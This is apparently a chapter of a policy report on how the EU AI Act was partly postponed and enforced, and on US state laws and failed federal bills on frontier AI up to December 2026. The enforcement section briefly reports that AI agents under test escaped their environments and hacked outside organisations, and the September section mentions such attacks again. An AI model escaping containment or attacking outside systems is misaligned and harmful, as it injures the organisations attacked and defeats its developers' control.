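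## The European Union's AI Act: a law passed, then postponed in part

Unlike the NIH guidelines, which bound only institutions that took federal money, the European Union's AI Act covers any company that offers AI in the EU, wherever it is based and whoever pays for its research. But the Act's duties start on different dates, and in July 2026 legislators postponed several of them, days before the first of those was due to start. Developers have therefore had to plan for duties that might be postponed, and for a year they had duties that nobody could enforce.

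The Act distinguishes models from systems. General-purpose models, which include frontier developers' main models, can perform many different tasks. A system is a product built on a model, such as a chatbot or a tool for screening job applicants. Systems count as high-risk if people use them in sensitive areas such as recruitment, policing and critical infrastructure, or if they are safety components of products such as lifts and toys.

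### The timetable and its revision

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) entered into force on August 1, 2024, and its duties were due to start in stages over the following three years. In November 2025 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws and enforces many of them, proposed a package of changes known as the Digital Omnibus. The resulting law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before most of the duties for high-risk AI systems would have started.

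| Provision | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for new general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission can investigate and fine model providers | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Models released before August 2, 2025 must comply | August 2, 2027 | Unchanged |
| Systems already on sale must mark AI-generated content | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk uses | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
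| Duties for high-risk systems in products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The Commission had wanted the dates for the high-risk rules to depend on when technical standards were ready, with the dates in the table as final deadlines. The European Parliament and the member states fixed the dates instead. They also set the deadline for companies to begin marking AI-generated content two months earlier than the Commission had proposed, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*.

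The postponement did not cover the duties for general-purpose models. Every provider of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks and loss of control. The law firm Mishcon de Reya puts the maximum fine for a missing summary at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The postponement therefore mostly helped companies that sell AI products for sensitive uses, and did little for frontier developers as makers of models. The Commission still had to wait more than five years after proposing the Act before it could fine these developers.

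### Who pressed for delay

The campaign for postponement began with a wider request. On July 3, 2025, 46 chief executives of European companies published a letter asking for a two-year pause in both the high-risk duties and the duties for models, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* (Caroli and Uuk, 2025) describes the letter as the latest attempt to "stop the clock". *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act*, by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, reported that some member states and EU institutions were also discussing a postponement of the model rules.

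The Commission refused the next day. "We have legal deadlines established in a legal text," said a spokesperson quoted by the compliance firm Prighter. In September the EU's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, still opposed delaying the Act but stressed that standards and national authorities had to be in place, according to MLex's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*. Two months later the Commission proposed the delay. A company that believed the July statement would have spent those months preparing for a deadline that was then moved by sixteen months.

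By spring 2026 the main dispute was over what else the postponement should include. The centre-right in Parliament, backed by Germany, wanted products such as machinery and medical devices to follow their own sectoral laws instead of the AI Act. The EU AI Act Newsletter reports that talks collapsed over this proposal, which the centre-left and several member states opposed. Chancellor Merz pushed for the change without the support of his Social Democratic coalition partners. Siemens wanted an end to "double regulation", while Parliament's lead negotiator, Brando Benifei, warned that a complete shift would split the Act into twelve separate compliance systems, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*.

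The disagreement nearly let the original date take effect by default. In comments that the Council of the EU (2026) collected from member states, Finland objected to adding new prohibitions to the bill because they would delay it and leave companies less sure what was coming. Negotiators reached a deal on May 7 after nine hours of talks. It moved machinery out of the Act's main requirements, kept medical devices in, and added a ban on apps that create fake nude images of people. Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026) reported that critics saw the deal as Europe caving in to Big Tech. Much of the pressure, however, came from European manufacturers and the German government.

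### How a date changes what companies do

Political division usually delays rules, but here it threatened to delay the postponement, so companies had to decide whether to prepare without knowing if the original date would hold. Suppose preparing costs a company €1 million and being unprepared when the rules take effect costs €4 million. Preparing is then worthwhile if the company thinks the date has more than a 25% chance of holding. Each postponement gives companies a reason to lower their estimate of that chance the next time. If enough of them then fail to prepare, their unreadiness becomes an argument for another postponement.

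Transition periods create a different incentive, because they reward a company for releasing a product before a certain day. The Act has two kinds.

A model placed on the EU market before August 2, 2025 had two years from that date to comply, while one placed there later had to comply at once. Under the Commission's guidelines, further development after a model's large pre-training run generally counts as part of the same model, according to Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025). Pre-training is the first and usually longest stage, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. A developer could therefore release a model in July 2025 and keep improving it under the transition period. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* warned that companies might label new versions as updates to take advantage of this.

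The rule for high-risk systems is more generous, because it has no general end date. A company that sells one unit of a system before the duties start can keep selling the system without certification as long as its design stays essentially the same. A recruitment tool first sold in November 2027 can therefore stay exempt indefinitely, while one first sold in January 2028 must comply. Only systems meant for public authorities have a final deadline, in August 2030. By moving the date, the Omnibus gave companies sixteen more months to bring products under this exemption. It also gave them a reason to avoid significant changes afterwards, which could include changes that make a product safer.

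The year without enforcement gave developers a third advantage. Suppose a developer with an annual turnover of €20 billion would earn an extra €60 million by releasing a model a month early, before finishing the work the Act requires. The maximum fine is €600 million, so an early release is profitable only if the chance of that fine is below 10%. Before August 2026 the Commission could not impose a fine. A developer that expected to be fined later could still publish a missing document before enforcement began, but it could no longer test a model before releasing it. A gap in enforcement therefore does more harm when a duty must be met before release.

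### Did any developer time a release by the law?

There is no good evidence that any developer rushed out a model to beat August 2, 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5, the best-known release near that date, on August 7, five days after the duties began, even though releasing it a week earlier could have let the company claim two years to comply. OpenAI might have regarded GPT-5 as a continuation of an older model, in which case the date made no difference, or it might have cared more about finishing the product. Release dates cannot show whether the deadline affected a company's timing, because companies also respond to their rivals' launches. Proof would probably require internal documents.

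The evidence on compliance with paperwork requirements is much clearer. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, a provider must publish its training-data summary by the day it places a model on the EU market. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (December 2025) found that OpenAI, Google and the French company Mistral had all released new models without an adequate summary, each publishing only a brief description.

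OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) gives April 23, 2026 as the date the model reached the EU market. The first version of the summary is dated July 29, 97 days later and four days before the Commission could impose fines. OpenAI also states there that GPT-5.5 is not a modification of an earlier model, so in this case the company did not use the label Open Future had worried about.

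Other companies seem to have worked to the same deadline. On August 7, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that many more providers had published summaries by the time enforcement began. The lab gave most of the summaries a C for transparency and a C− or D for usefulness. It could not tell why GPT-5.6 Luna had a summary and GPT-5.6 Sol did not, although one summary may legally cover both if they share a base model.

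Open Future had suggested that the documents might be missing because each company was waiting for another to publish first, or because companies did not want to admit that they all train on roughly the same public data. The burst of publication around August 2 supports the first explanation, and the vagueness of the summaries is consistent with the second. In either case, companies largely waited to publish until penalties became possible, although the duty had begun earlier.

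### The code of practice and access to models

The Commission also offered developers a voluntary code of practice for meeting the duties for general-purpose models. It was due by May 2025 but arrived in July, partly because of criticism from American technology companies and the Trump administration, according to Caroli and Uuk. Baker McKenzie's *General-purpose AI Obligations Under the EU AI Act Kick in* (2025) dates its formal approval to August 1, the day before the duties began. The delay led to speculation that the duties would be postponed too. The law firm Skadden (2025) read the Commission's guidance as an informal acknowledgment that companies might need some leniency at first.

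Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code, according to the German legal blog Datenschutz-Notizen. Meta publicly refused, as Dataconomy reported. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Meta may also have hoped that refusing would weaken the rules. Signatories can rely on the code to show that they comply with the Act. Meta must still comply, but it has to show this in some other way.

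Signing was also weak evidence of compliance. OpenAI, Google and Mistral had all signed, accepting a duty to publish summaries, but then did not publish them. Rivals could easily see that the summaries were missing, and each may have taken that as permission to wait.

There is little sign that the Act kept frontier models out of Europe. GPT-5, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.5 all went on sale there while the duties applied. The clearest dispute over withholding a model was about officials' access to it. In May 2026, Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI’s intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026) reported that Anthropic had not yet agreed to a similar arrangement for Mythos, the model that had alarmed the White House. Anthropic was already restricting Mythos for security reasons, so the lack of an agreement in May does not show that it was avoiding the Act. It later offered access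 to the EU's cybersecurity agency.

The Commission could only ask for access at that point. Virkkunen told members of Parliament that access to information and, where necessary, models would become mandatory in August. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission had planned to rely on warnings from a panel of independent scientists in the meantime. But when enforcement began a year later, the Commission wrote that the panel had "recently held its first meeting", so it probably did little to fill the gap. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises models, has about 140 staff, 40 of whom work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe.

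### The first test of enforcement

The Commission used its new powers within a month. By August 26, it had sent more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia requests for information on cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) adds that the Commission left out some developers because it had already been in close contact with them.

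During the summer, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing got out of their test environments and hacked other organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that the office had found these insufficient and sent formal requests. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission is preparing formal investigations that could open in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the replies. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

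Whether the Commission can punish the developers is disputed because the models were still being tested. The Act's preamble excludes product research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market or into service, and the Commission repeats this exclusion in its public guide to the Act. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays comments that both sides made to Euronews. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as a product in service. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could do so once a model escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

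Scannell's reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of the text, but the Commission has at least two ways around it. It could treat the incidents as a breach of the duty to assess risks, which both companies have because they already sell advanced models in Europe. It could also argue that a company puts a model into service when its own staff start using it for real work. This second argument would not obviously cover an agent that was only being tested, but it would bring more of a developer's internal activity under the Act.

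The answer matters because much of the race takes place before release. If the Act applies only to models on the market, a developer can use an unreleased model to speed up its own research without triggering the duties for that model. The Act would then give developers a reason to keep models inside the company, where outsiders learn less about them. If the Commission's interpretation prevails, developers will have a stronger reason to contain their models during testing, but the Act still won't limit how fast they may improve them.

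### Was the postponement justified?

Supporters of the delay had a good argument about high-risk systems. The Act sets general requirements, for instance on accuracy and risk management, and technical standards turn these into steps that an engineer can follow. The standards were late, which Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives as a reason for the postponement. Many of the national authorities that would supervise companies were late too. Enforcing the original date would have meant penalizing some companies for not following steps that had yet to be written. Companies could also have spent money on one interpretation of the law and then had to start again when the standards arrived.

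Opponents answer that a postponement rewards companies that did not prepare. A careful company has already paid for staff and audits, while a competitor that did not can sell for sixteen more months without those costs. People affected by a flawed recruitment or policing system also wait longer for the law's protection. The Commission could have preserved some of the incentive to prepare by keeping the date and promising not to fine companies that were making a reasonable effort. But businesses would then have depended on the goodwill of regulators in 27 countries, which might not have reassured investors much.

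The case for delay was weaker for general-purpose models. Caroli and Uuk argued in July 2025 that those rules were ready, and the template for training-data summaries was available before the duty to publish them began. Large developers had the staff to fill it in. Several still waited until penalties were close, which suggests that more time alone would not have improved compliance. Earlier enforcement would probably have done more, at least for the documents they had to publish.

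### A European law and a race run mainly elsewhere

The Act applies to American and Chinese developers only through their sales in Europe. An older objection is that such rules drive investment away. Brookings' *The global AI race*, a commentary from late 2024, cited a projection that compliance costs of about €400,000 per company would reduce AI investment in Europe by 20% over five years. Costs on that scale could discourage a start-up, but a frontier developer spends billions on data centers, so they would not slow it or give it much reason to leave.

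The fines are larger but still small compared with what developers expect to win. If a developer's future profits are worth 20 times its annual turnover, a fine of 3% of turnover is 0.15% of that value. In the fixed-prize example based on *Racing to Ruin*, charging both companies 0.15% of the prize for every further year of development would make them stop about four weeks earlier, while charging 6% would make them stop three years earlier. The Act also allows a model to be removed from the EU market. That would cost a developer more than the fine, but only for as long as European sales mattered to it.

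The Act requires developers to assess and reduce certain risks. It is not designed to slow development, and because it does not limit how much computing power developers use for research, Gan's model implies that it would have little effect on their pace. A thorough risk assessment could still delay a release, and a developer that prepares one for Europe may find it easier to use the same procedures everywhere.

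The Act also covers developers less evenly in practice than in law. The AI Accountability Lab found a training-data summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, although DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and others had recently released models. Several of these companies publish their models' weights, so Europeans can download the models even if the developer has no office or sales in the EU. A fine would be hard to collect from such a company. This gives Chinese developers a small advantage while the Act mainly requires documents and risk assessments, but the advantage would grow if the EU tried to impose a real limit on the speed of AI development.

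The Act may have more influence through the information it gives officials. Under procedures that came into force on August 10, 2026, the Commission can demand information and have experts evaluate a model. It must protect trade secrets, so it cannot simply pass one developer's plans to another. But it could confirm that a developer had carried out a promised safety measure, if the measure concerned a model the Act covers. That would provide some of the verification that the companies in Fudenberg and Koh's models need.

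## United States law in 2025 and 2026: state rules, attempts to override them, and bills that did not pass

Unlike the European Union, which has one AI law with several starting dates, the United States has no national law on frontier AI, and its binding rules come from individual states. Since 2025, federal politicians have tried to override the state laws and have drafted national ones to replace them, but by early December 2026 Congress had neither overridden the state laws nor passed a replacement.

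### What California and New York require

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down. SB 53, which he signed on September 29, 2025, mainly requires developers to disclose information. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

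Each of these large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after lawmakers agreed to amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

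| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York), as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Large developers must publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Their safety protocols |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

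The penalties are low. Suppose again that a developer could earn an extra $60 million by releasing a model a month early. A $1 million fine would be less than 2% of that, even if the developer were certain to pay it. Bad publicity may deter developers more than the fines do.

SB 53 also holds companies to their own written frameworks. A detailed framework gives a developer more ways to break the law than a vague one does, so developers have a reason to promise less than they intend to do.

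SB 53 goes further than the EU's AI Act in requiring large developers to regularly send the state a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. California's officials may therefore hear about a danger before a model's release. But the summaries are confidential, and in Fudenberg and Koh's models, rival companies need to know what each other is doing. The two states' laws, like the EU's Act, don't limit computing power for research, so they wouldn't do much to slow development.

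Most leading American developers are based in California, and all of them do business there. California's law therefore comes close to a common rule for American companies, though it would be hard to enforce against a Chinese developer with no office in the state.

### From a moratorium to an executive order

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, with no federal rules in their place. In the Senate, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, linked the moratorium to federal money for broadband. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed with Cruz on a five-year version and then withdrew her support because she thought it would leave children and artists unprotected. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

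That vote makes the opposition look broader than it was. Once the moratorium was certain to lose, its supporters had little reason to vote for it, and Cruz himself voted to remove it. Republican leaders tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill later that year and failed again.

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court. He directed the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. He also called for a draft federal law that would preempt state rules, with exceptions for matters such as child safety.

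An executive order gives instructions to federal officials and cannot repeal a state law. A state law loses force only if it conflicts with an act of Congress or with a rule that an agency made under powers from Congress, or if a court finds it unconstitutional. The privacy group EPIC makes a slightly broader claim, that no president or agency can override state AI laws. It has contested every federal move toward preemption since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026). The order could still make a state hesitate, since lawsuits are expensive and states want broadband money. Hochul nonetheless signed the RAISE Act about a week after the order.

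Disagreement over preemption, much of it among Republicans, caused the delay in 2025. It delayed the removal of state rules, so SB 53 could take effect on time. A bill can fail at many stages in Congress, which protects state laws from being overridden and developers from new federal laws.

The next attempt to override state laws came in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. In exchange, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would have faced audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and labor unions and consumer advocates also objected. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes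 three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

### The race with China as a reason for preemption

Supporters of preemption say that different rules in every state would hold American companies back while Chinese ones moved ahead. Arbel and Tokson quote a technology lobbyist who warned that "a fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down." The head of an industry association called the ten-year moratorium important in the race against China, and advertisements for it used the same argument. Some in both parties fear falling behind China. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, has warned that a country behind China on AI would be behind in everything.

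There is a reasonable case for overriding state rules. California has about an eighth of the country's people, and the rest have no vote on a law that may govern the AI they use. A company can satisfy both states' current reporting deadlines by always meeting the shorter one, but if ten states each required their own test before release, a launch could take months longer. Arbel and Tokson also acknowledge that some technological leads, such as those in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, have lasted for decades.

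They expect AI to be different because its methods spread through publications, products and staff who change jobs. Faster American work can also speed up Chinese work. Anthropic documented that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its models and train their own models on the answers. If leaks like this are the main threat to the American lead, requiring companies to guard their models better might preserve more of that lead than letting them release models sooner.

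Arbel and Tokson also point out that governments weigh costs and benefits when they regulate medicines, cars and power stations, even though those industries also face foreign competition. They accept that leading in AI has some value, and want American companies to lead on reliability and safety as well as capability.

Concern about China is at least as good a reason for a single national standard as for a moratorium. If the problem is that state rules conflict, one federal rule would solve it, while the 2025 moratorium would have done so by leaving most of the subject unregulated. And SB 53 currently requires documents and reports, which take a frontier developer very little time compared with training a model.

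### What the industry spent, and on which side

AI companies and their investors have funded both sides of this dispute, but they have given far more to the side that wants lighter or purely national rules. Leading the Future, a political committee that wants a single national framework, announced that it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's legislature and was running for Congress. Meta committed about $65 million to committees working to elect state legislators friendlier to AI. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

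The ratio between those sums is more than nine to one, but they count money raised or promised early in the campaign, through February, rather than final spending. They also leave out Public First Action's other donors.

The spending had not led to preemption by December. It may have had less visible effects, since a legislator who expects a well-funded opponent might never propose a strict bill. Anthropic's donation also makes it difficult to treat the industry as a single obstacle to regulation.

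### Who wanted what in September 2026

Pressure on Congress rose sharply in early September, after AI agents hacked outside systems and former researchers at the leading companies publicly warned of the danger. Amodei and other company leaders were also calling for pacing. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) reported that the president wanted to build faster and regulate less, while Democrats agreed that the matter was urgent but had no common plan. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found that no bill had enough support to pass. The table draws mainly on these two accounts.

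| Who | What they wanted |
|---|---|
| Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI, with up to 20 years in prison for violators |
| Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar | Make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them |
| Representatives Obernolte and Trahan | Public safety frameworks, and a three-year override of state laws on AI development |
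| Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal | A testing program in the Energy Department |
| Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran | A "kill switch" in powerful models, and shutdown orders from the Department of Homeland Security |
| Senator Ruben Gallego | A bipartisan select committee on AI that could issue subpoenas |
| Speaker Mike Johnson | A meeting with the companies first, and no law until Congress has a solution |

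The Sanders and Casar ban was the only one of these proposals that would have stopped the race outright. It divided Democrats, and Johnson ruled out a moratorium on the grounds that America would lose its edge over China. Gallego's committee would have imposed no duties on developers, but its subpoenas could have given Congress information that companies do not disclose.

The bill that Thune was negotiating with Klobuchar had the best chance of passing because Thune, as Senate majority leader, could decide which bills reached the floor. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) describes its terms as of September 11. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, meaning that they would have to design their products to prevent catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the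 company could challenge the decision in federal court. States could no longer enforce their own laws on some of the same risks, such as the use of AI to design biological weapons.

The talks stalled within three weeks. On September 10, Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that senators might introduce the bill the following week. A day later, Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, reported that Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, had raised concerns. By September 29, Cruz and Klobuchar had told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that they had reached a standstill and that no committee would act before the election, and Cruz said he was frustrated.

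One disagreement was over who should run the tests (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Cantwell wanted scientists at the Energy Department's national laboratories to test the most powerful models, and Hawley and Blumenthal also wanted to put their program in that department. Trahan preferred the Commerce Department, so that the public could see the work and the security agencies would not control it. The choice affects the quality of the tests and also determines which congressional committees will oversee them, so senators who agree that AI should be tested can still have reasons to oppose each other's bills.

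Preemption was another obstacle. Cantwell opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak, while Cruz wanted any federal standard to address what he called a patchwork of state laws. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a separate framework for catastrophic risks that Cantwell released. The two senior members of the committee that would have to approve a bill were therefore working on different proposals.

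Congress also had little time. Cruz had cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess to focus on child safety. In September the House planned to meet for only one more week before the November 3 election, and the Senate for three. Some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported that Hawley and Blumenthal pressed the leaders of both chambers for a vote on their bill. The only measure with a plausible chance before the election addressed AI's effect on household electricity bills, and News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) called it relatively toothless.

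Any bill Congress passed also faced a possible veto from President Trump, who had called the alarm about AI a "hoax" and said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Basu thought that any meaningful regulation would have to survive a veto and that agreement was unlikely before early 2029. The prospect of a veto can stop a bill long before it reaches the president, because few legislators want to spend scarce time and political favours on one that will not become law.

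### The bill that one senator stopped

A different bill, by Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, failed on September 29. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), it would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with the power to set mandatory technical standards and security controls for developers. Frontier developers would have had to give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release, have safety plans, and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident imminently threatened national security.

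Warner asked for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill at once if no member objects. Cruz objected, but Thune could still have scheduled an ordinary vote if he had been willing to use several of the Senate's remaining days on it.

Cruz objected that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and he wanted a role for independent judges. He also thought it should deal with state laws, spoke of an economic and ideological race with China, and warned against legislating hastily or behind closed doors. So disagreements over preemption and the remedy both played a part.

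Despite the objection, Warner and Cruz both accepted that federal officials should have some power over the most advanced models, which few Republican leaders had said a year earlier. The draft that Cruz was negotiating would also have let the government block a dangerous model. They had not settled who would hold the federal power, who could overrule it, or whether the states would keep their own powers.

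Party affiliation explains only some of this. The next day, Cruz blocked a bill by Blackburn, a fellow Republican, that would have let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Hawley, another Republican, had just argued in the *Washington Post* for mandatory testing before release.

### The case for a cautious Congress

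Cruz had reason to want a slower process, because Warner's bill did not yet have a number and unanimous consent would have passed it without an amendment or a recorded vote. People who want strong regulation have made similar complaints about procedure. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) argue that Schumer made a serious mistake in 2023 by conducting much of the Senate's work on AI in private.

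A law passed in a hurry could also be flawed. A board might approve dangerous models on weak evidence, as Westover fears assessors would under a cap on risk, and give the public false confidence. A threshold set today, such as a number of computing operations, may not cover a more efficient model next year. Congress rarely revisits a subject soon after legislating on it, so errors could remain in the law for a long time.

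Giving officials the power to decide which models Americans may use is also dangerous. A president could pressure the board to delay a company that had criticized him and to speed up approval of a friend's product. Democrats who distrust Trump would have given that power to his Commerce Department. Cruz wanted a role for judges, which is a sensible protection against this.

Rules can also protect large companies from small ones. Trump's allies in Silicon Valley suspect that the leading developers raise alarms to get regulations that suit them. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, says developers who think the frontier is moving too fast can slow down without making their competitors do the same.

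A 45-day review could also meaningfully reduce the American lead over China. DeepSeek matched the first reasoning model about four months after its release, so a review that delayed the American model by the full 45 days would have used up more than a third of that lead. The actual delay would usually be shorter, because companies already spend some of that time testing a finished model, but it would grow if the board were understaffed.

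Finally, by waiting, Congress could see what the state laws achieve before it settles on one rule for the country. California's law has been in force for less than a year, and New York's has not taken effect. Johnson said he would recall the House and hold a vote "if we had the solution".

These are good arguments against choosing a permanent remedy in a week, but they are much weaker against the parts of Warner's bill that would have produced information. Congress can require accident reports before it knows how to prevent accidents, and it is less likely to find a solution without those reports. Johnson's test would be easier to accept if he had said what evidence would satisfy it or had supported a law to collect that evidence.

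Sacks's advice ignores what a developer loses by slowing down alone. In Gan's model, one company's restraint does some good, but far less than a rule for all three. Johnson gave similar advice, saying that companies could slow down if they wished, but he also said that a moratorium would give up America's edge over China. If all the American companies chose to slow down, they would give up the same edge.

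### From the election to December

The Democrats won majorities in both chambers on November 3. Hickok and Rotenberg cite exit polls in which more than half of voters rated AI and data centers as a major or crucial influence on how they voted. The question combined AI with data centers, which many people oppose for their effect on electricity and water, so the result does not mean that voters want a limit on frontier models. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) describes a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI, but that aim could cover almost any of the bills.

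AI then became an issue in the contest to lead the Senate. Senator John Hickenlooper wrote to the two candidates, Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, that the Senate was "acting too slowly" (Hickenlooper, 2026). He asked for a plan on the first day of the new Congress, with support for outside evaluators, and suggested considering a ban on AI systems that improve themselves without human direction. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (Giella, 2026) reports that Van Hollen replied by promising mandatory independent evaluation of the leading companies and liability for the risks they create.

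Both senators also proposed a new committee. Hickenlooper, like Gallego, wanted one in the Senate, while Van Hollen wanted one shared by both chambers. Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) placed the idea within a debate about how to act fast. A special committee could bring together expertise that is now scattered, but it will take time to set up. Unless it can send bills to the floor itself, the existing committees will also still have to agree. Hickenlooper expected his committee to complement the existing ones, which suggests that the disputes over jurisdiction would remain.

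According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), there were three serious bills on frontier AI by December 4. Trahan's FRONTIER Act was a revised outline, and the SAFE AI Act was a draft by two Democrats and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a license before releasing an advanced model. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. FRONTIER is the least prescriptive.

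None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. Over eighteen months, the main proposals in Congress moved from a ten-year ban on state rules with nothing in return, to a three-year freeze in exchange for audits, and then to a federal standard that would add to state law. The bills had also converged on the same remedy and the same department, so uncertainty about what to do explains less of the delay now than it did in September.

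Even if Democrats hold 56 Senate seats, the highest figure Hickenlooper mentions, they would need four Republicans to end debate on a bill, and eleven, along with two thirds of the House, to override a veto. Dropping preemption makes the bills easier for Democrats to support but probably harder for Republicans such as Cruz. An agreement might still be possible if the federal standard replaced only state rules covering exactly the same duty.

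Any bill that has not passed by early January expires with the current Congress, and its sponsors have to start again. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the election to leave the patchwork of state laws in place, though it could bring a federal standard. If Congress passed a law at the end of 2027 and gave companies a year to prepare, its duties would begin at the end of 2028. If AI progress were twice as fast as before, developers would by then have made further advances that would previously have taken about four years.

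### What fills the gap

Only the states have made binding rules written for frontier developers. The White House has relied mainly on requests and on promises that companies signed there on September 29, but it has become more demanding. Hashim and colleagues report that its task force on superintelligence, the SI Force, told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. They add that the MONITOR Act's licenses would in effect make the administration's current practice law.

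A president can act faster than Congress, and a White House demand to every American frontier developer comes closer to a common rule than anything Congress has passed. But that president or a successor can drop the demand just as quickly, as Trump did with Biden's reporting requirements. A developer that invests in complying cannot know whether its competitors will still have to comply a year later.

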